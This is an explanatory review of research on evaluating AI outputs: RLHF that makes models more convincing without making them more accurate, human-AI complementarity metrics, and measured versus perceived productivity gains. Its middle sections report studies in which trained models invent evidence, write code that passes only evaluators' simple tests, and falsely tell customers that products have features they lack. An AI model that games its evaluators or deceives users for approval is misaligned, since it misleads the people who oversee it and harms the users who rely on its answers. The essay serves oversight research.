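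Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much additional labels help. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The best achievable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise that score by only about 40%. They also cite work showing that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that combining several reward models reduces the problem.

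Neither experiment can show what happens when people are consistently wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, but the noise was random, so it averages out with enough labels. If most raters miss the same error, training on more labels makes the reward model miss it more consistently.

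### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

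The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who usually wrote two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the evaluators' correlation with each other (0.63).

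Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to evaluate each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The study took 150 hours of their time and used 250 questions per task.

Approval rose in all three versions, but accuracy barely changed in any of them. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures, assuming accuracy did not change at all.

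| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in wrong answers approved, per hundred answers | +10.8 | +8.4 | +14.4 |
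| Change in correct answers rejected, per hundred answers | +4.8 | −1.0 | about 0 |

Clearer explanations of correct answers can't account for the higher approval, because nearly all of the increase came from wrong answers. In one version, evaluators also rejected more of the correct answers.

False acceptance rose by 24.1 points in the first reading version and 18.3 points in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Each version probably had about 100 such questions, which would give each increase a margin of error of about 13 points and leave its size uncertain, though the effect itself is clear.

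Evaluators did not try less hard. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). But the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the result applies to people who can check only parts of a text. More time might have reduced the effect.

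The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the simple tests evaluators tried. One of its programs passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

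Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, and found that accuracy rose and false acceptance increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

### Faults in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, because the program cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set lacked enough information to answer the questions.

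The reward model was given the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. This means a model that can only guess the answer can still earn more reward by arguing better. Accuracy in the Arena version was about 52% before training and 50% after, which is what guessing between two options would give.

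Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the Arena version with three changes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and rewrote the instructions so that the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward rose with it.

In another run, they kept the new model and instructions but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that had no access to them. Accuracy stayed near chance. They report that the "reward hacking" had disappeared, meaning that accuracy no longer fell while reward rose. Flat accuracy would still be a warning sign if human approval rose, but they had no human evaluators to measure approval. The run does show that most of the difference in accuracy came from access to the story.

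They did not retrain the other reading version or the programming model. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They suspect these limits explain only part of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They wanted to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and they never told a model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They added that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, though they agreed that leading AI companies probably have the resources to avoid it.

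The reply is a reasonable defense of the reward model but a weaker one of the shortened stories. Unlike a hurried rater, who can at least look up a quotation, this reward model could not look anything up. Raters being hurried also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper did not disclose these choices. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the story is not among them. However, the paper does not mention that the stories were shortened.

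The critique does not undermine the human results. Real evaluators worked equally hard but approved many more wrong answers from the trained models, so a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. The reading experiments can't show whether this happens in well-run training, or how large the effect would be there. The programming result is stronger evidence, but its reward came from two easy tests rather than human ratings.

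### Models trained on users' satisfaction

Users often rate an answer before they find out whether it was any good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with shopping assistants in *RLHS*. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer could see only the price. During training, an AI model played the customer and rated each conversation. The simulated customer's satisfaction ratings rose steadily, while the real value of its purchases fell until buying nothing would have been better.

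The researchers also trained a second assistant on ratings that the simulated customer gave after learning whether the product met its needs. They then had 200 people use one assistant or the other:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating once they knew the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
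| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the immediate ratings would have considered the two assistants equally good, despite a large difference in quality. The experiment has no human ratings of the model before training, so it can't show that people's approval rose.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, examined what assistants trained on immediate ratings told customers. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, training raised the share of answers claiming it did have the feature from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. These results come from models trained for the shopping study, so they help explain its findings but do not independently confirm them.

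The features were hidden, so even a very skilled customer could not have spotted these false claims. Later ratings solved the problem, which better raters could not have done. The clearest case outside the laboratory is still OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

There is also evidence that preference training gets too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every published checkpoint of several fully open models and concludes that most of it arises earlier, when models learn from large amounts of general text and then from example answers. This fits Shapira and colleagues' analysis, in which training on preferences can amplify only what a model already does. A team should therefore start measuring sycophancy before preference training begins, or it may blame its raters for a problem that was already there.

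### Tracking the sign with a small set of checked answers

A team needs a few hundred questions with known answers, which it keeps out of training. At several checkpoints, the model answers every question, and evaluators judge the answers without knowing which checkpoint produced them. No evaluator should see the same question twice. With 250 questions, each checkpoint takes about 12 hours of evaluators' time at three minutes per answer, or 42 hours at ten minutes.

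The questions should be hard enough that the model gets many of them wrong. To detect a rise in false acceptance from 45% to 65% with the usual statistical confidence, the team needs about 95 wrong answers from each checkpoint. That takes about 190 questions if the model is wrong half the time, and more than 600 if it is wrong 15% of the time.

The team should calculate false acceptance in two ways. Using only the questions that both checkpoints get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, shows whether the model has become more convincing on the same material. Using all the wrong answers from each checkpoint shows what share of errors evaluators would now accept. The second figure can rise even if the model is no more persuasive, because an improving model stops making the mistakes that are easy to spot.

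Between these human checks, the team can plot the reward model's score against accuracy at almost no cost. If reward rises and accuracy doesn't, it should ask people to judge the latest answers:

- If human approval has not risen either, the model is exploiting a mistake in the reward model, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Fresh ratings of the new answers should help.
- If human approval has risen and false acceptance with it, the evaluators are missing the errors too. More ratings from the same people under the same conditions would reinforce the problem, so they need more time, better information or help from specialists.

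Before drawing either conclusion, the team should check that the model and the reward model have all the information they need. The team can also train a copy of the model with true correctness as the reward. If accuracy still doesn't rise, the problem is probably the training setup or the model's ability, and the flat curve is only weak evidence about the evaluators.

Questions with known answers can't cover work that has no answer key, such as advice or long reports, where convincing errors may be more common. For advice, the team can ask users to rate the same conversation again once they know how things turned out. In the shopping study, that second rating fell by more than a point for the assistant that had misled people and hardly changed for the other.

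## What people add to an AI's own judgement

When an AI can judge an item by itself, a person's judgement is useful only if it is sometimes right where the AI's is wrong. A company can measure this by having people and an AI judge the same items separately, then comparing both with the ground truth. People can become much worse at correcting the AI while their overall accuracy stays the same.

### Opportunity and risk

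Shi and colleagues divide the items on which only one side is right into two shares:

Ω = Pr(human right, AI wrong)

R = Pr(human wrong, AI right)

The opportunity, Ω, is the share of cases in which a person's answer would correct the AI's, and the risk, R, is the share in which it would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Human accuracy minus AI accuracy equals Ω − R. Someone who picked the right answer whenever the person or the AI had it would have an accuracy equal to the AI's plus Ω. This beats the more accurate of the two by the smaller of Ω and R.

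Ω also equals the AI's error rate multiplied by human accuracy on the items the AI got wrong. When Ω is near zero, people correct almost none of the AI's answers, either because the AI rarely errs or because people no longer recognise its errors. Only the second is a failure of evaluation, so a company should report human accuracy on the AI's errors alongside Ω.

If every item in the running example is a yes-or-no question, rejecting the AI's answer means giving the other one, so Ω = pd and R = (1−p)f. For the older model, Ω is 24% and R is 7%, and using the evaluators' answers instead of the AI's raises accuracy from 70% to 87%. For the newer model, Ω is 6% and R is 8.5%, so doing this lowers accuracy from 85% to 82.5%. If evaluators had still caught 80% of errors, Ω would have been 12% and accuracy would have risen to 88.5%.

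Ω includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, someone tossing a coin will correct half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 35% of the time, the coin produces an Ω of 17.5%, but nobody can know in advance which of its answers to use. A company can check for luck by having a second group judge the same items. If both groups know something, the second will tend to correct the same errors as the first, while a group of coin-tossers will repeat only half of the first group's corrections.

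Specialists can measure Ω and R by checking only the items on which the person and the AI disagree, because the other items count towards neither. To calculate how often people are right when the AI is wrong, specialists also need to check some of the items on which the two agree, since both may be wrong. Detecting a fall in Ω from 12% to 6% with the usual statistical confidence takes about 350 items in each measurement. A company can take these measurements before release, provided people give their answers before they see the AI's.

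### People and AI on safety tasks

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported 35,613 judgements by 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which claims about a culture were true. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer. People were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Only people were right on 12.7% of items (Ω), and only Claude was right on 15.5% (R), so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy.

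The researchers kept only data sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so this Ω is not an estimate for ordinary AI outputs. They rejected two benchmarks on which the model scored about 96%, where Ω could not have exceeded about 4%.

Luck could also account for some of the possible gain from combining people's answers with Sonnet's, since about half of the items had only two possible answers. On the held-out deception questions from the Liar's Bench data set, people scored 46.9% and Sonnet 46.6%, and picking the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 61.5%. On two-answer questions, two people tossing coins would each score about 50%, and picking between their answers in the same way would score about 75%.

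Luck is a weaker explanation for CulturalBench, where raters had to mark each of four proposed answers as true or false and get all four right. Ω was still about 11%. But roughly 96 of the 134 human corrections were on questions where Sonnet had marked more than one answer as true, and 93% of the questions had exactly one true answer. Telling Sonnet to expect one answer might have fixed many of these errors without human help.

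On one group of household robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. People would produce this pattern if they were simply stricter than Sonnet. They were still more useful here than on the deception questions, especially if letting a robot do something dangerous is worse than refusing a safe task.

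To benefit from Ω, a company needs to know when to prefer the person's answer. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and pairing of people with an AI. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

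An earlier paper, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), compared online raters with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. People scored 49.9%, the AI scored 68.9%, and Ω was 8.9%. Here too, the best way of choosing between them added little to the AI's accuracy. The gain was 0.4 points, which the study was far too small to distinguish from zero. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the higher Ω in the later one doesn't mean that people are catching up.

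### Fewer corrections with AI help

Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of helping raters. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into parts and answered those for which it had high confidence. Raters could edit these answers and fill in the rest.

The table compares each method with the answers the same model gave by itself. Some of the figures are derived from others in the paper.

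| | No help, compared with Sonnet | Candidate answers from Sonnet | No help, compared with Gemini | Question split by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 76.3% | 83.6% | 77.8% | 89.3% |
| Opportunity Ω | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Risk R | 15.5% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
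| Accuracy of a perfect choice | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

Overall accuracy changed by two points or less, but people corrected about 40% fewer of the AI's errors. A company that tracked only its raters' accuracy would have missed this.

The researchers call these comparisons observational because they ran each condition as a separate study and can't show that they assigned raters at random. The groups may therefore have differed in ability. But a less able group would probably have done worse on all items, whereas the assisted raters did worse only where the AI was wrong and better where it was right, as they would if they were following its suggestions.

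In one example, a user asked a chatbot how their "demographic trend" affected their risk of an eating disorder, and the chatbot answered as if the user were male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information. All three unassisted raters correctly called the second reply deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included that verdict and the reason for it, but also the argument that the reply was truthful. Two of the three raters who saw both wrongly chose the verdict that it was truthful.

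On Liar's Bench, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. The arguments for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive, or the questions may have misled both people and Sonnet in the same way.

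Splitting the question into parts often left people little to do. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

Poor advice explains some of the results. Neither assistant could search the web, although the models used for comparison could on two of the data sets. On one of these, a set of factual questions, Sonnet's candidates lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points. Without that data set, raters who saw Sonnet's candidates would have been slightly more accurate overall than raters without help.

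### Why AI help worked for court documents

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., July 2026) seems to contradict these results. The study randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt collection cases with or without an AI assistant. The defendants had not responded, so the court could rule for the company claiming the debt if its documents met certain legal requirements. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave a verdict on each of seven requirements and linked it to quotations from the documents. Students who used it were 5.3 points more accurate and, on average, 25.9% faster. The time savings were statistically significant on five of the seven requirements, where they ranged from 24% to 34%.

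Much of the contradiction disappears if we compare the assisted students with the AI instead of with unassisted students. Averaged over the seven requirements, unassisted students were right 88.4% of the time, the AI alone 92.7% and assisted students 93.7%. Students who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would have gained 4.3 of the 5.3 percentage points. Assisted students added about one point to the AI's own judgement, and Worledge and colleagues did not show that this difference was statistically significant.

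The same calculation for the safety tasks gives a similar result for one method and a worse result for the other. People who answered questions that Gemini had split up were 1.1 points more accurate than Gemini alone, while those who saw Sonnet's candidates were 3.6 points less accurate than Sonnet alone. AI help looks much better in the court study partly because the legal AI was over four points more accurate than unassisted people, so following it made them more accurate, whereas Gemini was only about one point more accurate than unassisted people.

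The law students also relied too much on the AI. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, but tended to do slightly worse on those cases than unassisted students. This did little harm because the AI was rarely wrong.

Most of the students' improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that the assistant prevented about 75 wrong decisions out of 1,428. About eight of these were missed defects, since unassisted students caught about 67 of the 89 defects and assisted students caught about 75. The rest were rejections of valid documents. Because there were so few defects, the study is much better evidence that the assistant prevents unnecessary rejections than that it helps people find errors.

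Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI help works best where people can check an answer faster than they could find it. Finding the date of a debtor's last payment may mean searching dozens of pages, but checking it takes a moment once the assistant has highlighted the relevant sentence. Some of the largest time savings came on requirements that involved this kind of search. Someone deciding whether a message is deceptive can't check the answer against a single sentence in this way.

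An experiment at Google DeepMind supports the idea that evidence is more useful than a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online raters check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right on only 60.5%, while the majority verdict of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%.

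The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on these 280 sentences. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations did better than unassisted individual raters where its verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse where its verdict was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did even better where the verdict was right, at about 85%, but significantly worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when the researchers used the majority verdict of raters with evidence for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest.

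When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more practised raters, showing them evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help. A company should therefore measure Ω again as its raters gain experience, even if it keeps the same AI.

The law students did well even though they also saw verdicts, so hiding the verdict is not always necessary. They had 80 minutes of training and an explicit checklist, and their AI was right far more often than DeepMind's was on those 280 difficult sentences. Nobody has tested both designs on the same task with equally accurate AIs, so we can't tell how much each of these differences mattered.

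### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Evidence may help less when people have to find it themselves after seeing the AI's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants said how likely each option was, saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

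On average, participants added nothing to GPT-4's accuracy, although each spent about 16 hours on research. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". GPT-4's lists of suggestions were often unhelpful. For the questions it had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

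Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. This is plausible, but no group researched the questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer. Some questions may have been misleading enough that people would have reached the same wrong answer without seeing GPT-4's. Comparison with a group that saw the answer only after researching the questions would show how much of the effect comes from seeing it first.

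The paper also re-examines a well-known success from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. They suggested that cross-examining the chatbot had helped. Recchia and colleagues analysed the conversations and found that, on a test of factual knowledge called MMLU, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none.

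Recchia's team concludes that many participants probably answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer. If so, the earlier success relied on people knowing things the model did not. The evidence is indirect, because people would send more messages about harder questions even if cross-examination helped. The explanation also doesn't fit the study's other test, on long stories that people had no time to read in full. In that test, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy.

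The strategy can improve results without anyone checking the AI's work, but the benefit shrinks as the AI improves. Suppose people know the answers to 20% of questions, and the AI is equally accurate on those and the rest. If the AI is right 70% of the time, people who answer what they know and accept its answer on everything else score 76%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they score 96%, so Ω falls from 6% to 1%. It would fall further if the AI's remaining errors were mostly on questions that people can't answer either.

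### Physicians editing model answers

There is some evidence of this change in medicine. OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers to medical questions against detailed criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, while doctors who wrote answers without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the doctors.

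This probably leaves doctors less to correct, but a model can outscore doctors and still make errors they would catch. On the safety tasks, people were less accurate than Sonnet overall but still corrected over a third of its errors. GPT-4.1 also scored the HealthBench answers, including its own. It agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but that doesn't rule out a bias toward answers like its own.

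Doctors may also add things that general criteria don't reward. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and many of the edits adapted them to local practice and patients' expectations. Patients need to know what their own hospital does, but that is hard to score with a benchmark meant to apply to patients anywhere.

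The amount of editing is a poor measure of Ω. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a small pilot, three physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the text in AI-drafted reports. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work but reported no significant time savings, because they still had to check everything. Few edits could mean that the drafts were good or that the physicians missed errors. To tell which, other specialists could score each report before and after editing, without knowing which version they were reading. The share of reports that editing improved would then correspond to Ω, and the share it made worse would correspond to R.

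## Gaps between the benefit users perceive and the benefit measured

The physicians who edited AI-drafted reports in that pilot noticed no significant time savings, but many other people say AI saves them a lot of time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 26% of US adults who use AI at work say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it. Among Anthropic staff, 59% say the same.

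These reports are a form of evaluation in which users judge whether the AI was worth using. Someone can judge every output correctly and still get this wrong, because the time saved depends on how long the task would have taken without AI, and the user sees only how long it took with it. The people who tried the shopping assistants eventually learned whether the product suited them, and their ratings changed, but someone who writes a program with AI never finds out how long it would have taken by hand. They may also notice that the work felt easier and assume that it went faster.

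### Slower with AI in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers' beliefs about AI with their actual working times. For the study, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks in open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

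Each developer listed tasks they needed to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could still choose not to use it. Those who used it mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

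| | Effect of allowing AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The measured effect comes from a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast for the task without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and including F corrects for this. Without that correction, the tasks with AI took 34% longer.

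The slowdown is only just statistically significant, and one alternative method that Becker and colleagues tried gives a somewhat wider interval. The gap between the time developers thought they saved and the measured effect is much better established. Even if AI added only 2% to task time, their estimate of a 20% saving would be off by 22 percentage points.

On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own timing and 25% by the length of the recordings, so errors in self-timing don't explain the slowdown.

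The participants could tell long tasks from short ones, but not how much difference AI made. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. If they remembered correctly how long their tasks with AI took, they must have greatly overestimated how long the same work would have taken by hand. A task that would take 100 minutes by hand took about 119 with AI, which would be a 20% saving only if the task took 149 minutes by hand.

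The time lost to using AI was also spread over many small delays. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and solving it without AI. In the recordings of tasks done with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. The finished code seemed about as good as the code they wrote without AI, so nobody could have discovered the slowdown by inspecting it.

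Practice might have helped, but the evidence is weak. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. But a second developer later told METR that they had underreported their experience, and including that developer's tasks reduced the speed-up for experienced users to roughly zero.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown, which was larger on the kinds of task developers knew best. They think AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

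### Mistaking ease for speed

After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some had said that working with AI felt like less effort, though another noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues doubt that people kept using the tool only because they misjudged its speed. If the developers valued the ease, it was reasonable to keep using the tool, and their mistake was to report the benefit as saved time.

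Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, measured time and effort separately on everyday tasks such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medallists. Their three experiments had 2,691 participants in total. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need, with and without an AI chatbot. Others then did the tasks either with the chatbot or without it.

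| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort without AI (1–7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (1–7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The chatbot saved people about two-thirds of the effort they expected it to save but only 13% of the time, and the 7.5 seconds saved were not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, people took ten seconds longer with AI than without it. Someone who judged the chatbot by how easy the work felt would probably have missed this. But in another of the experiments, where people chose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, so the effort savings may depend on the situation.

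People accurately predicted how long the task would take without AI but underestimated how long it would take with AI. They predicted 43.3 seconds with AI, but spent 48.7 seconds writing the prompt and 37.6 seconds dealing with the response. Their prediction is close to the time they spent on the response alone, so they may have forgotten to allow for writing the prompt.

These predictions came from people who had not done the tasks, so they don't show what users believe afterwards. The third experiment suggests that experience does not correct the mistake. People who had just done two tasks with the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Experience also did little to correct the METR developers' estimate of the time saved, which fell only from 24% to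 20%.

Perceived and measured benefits match more closely in some other fields. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI saved designers 20% of their time and they rated the tasks 16% easier. Designers who judged the time saved by how much easier the work felt would have been roughly right. The time estimate covers only people who completed the tasks, so it could be too high or too low if AI affected who finished.

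Users can also be too pessimistic. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) cites an earlier study of GitHub Copilot whose participants underestimated their gains. Excessive optimism seems more common, at least in programming. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found more positive results in studies that asked people about their productivity than in studies that measured it objectively. The review warns that the two kinds of study may not measure the same thing.

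### The second trial

The slowdown measured in 2025 does not apply to current AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI changed task time by −18% for the 10 developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the 47 new ones (−15% to +9%).

Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by then. It considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the effect, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to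 work without AI.

A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers withhold some tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 4% less with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the measured saving will be 4%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19. One developer in the trial described avoiding this kind of task.

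AI agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken.

METR's update doesn't compare the new results with the developers' own estimates, so it can't show whether the gap has closed. The gap could close because AI improved, even if developers were no better at judging how much it helps them. If the returning developers still thought that AI saved them 20% of their time, they would now be almost exactly right.

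### What "three times faster" means

People's beliefs about the benefit have also changed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, equivalent to tasks taking 67% less time. A year earlier, developers believed that AI saved them 20% of their time, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast.

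When METR asked survey respondents how much more value they produced with AI, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. On one of these questions, respondents also estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they had, although METR measured a slowdown. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so they may still have been right.

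Nobody measured the respondents' work, so the survey can't establish the size of any gap, but METR gives some reasons to doubt the reported gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Two of the questions should have produced roughly matching answers but did not. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the first trial and may have corrected for its findings, or overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

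Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so the results may not be typical of technical workers in general.

Even an accurate answer about speed can overstate the benefit. In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and making code changes. Each document or change takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still splits the day equally, they finish four documents and eight code changes.

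There are three ways to calculate the gain:

- The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%.
- If the value of a day's work is √(documents × code changes), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The gain in value lies between the other two because people shift their time towards whatever AI has made cheap:

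gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

The difference grows when AI greatly speeds up one kind of work. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the three gains are 67%, 124% and 200%. The engineer could truthfully say AI had made their current work three times as fast, although its value had only a little more than doubled.

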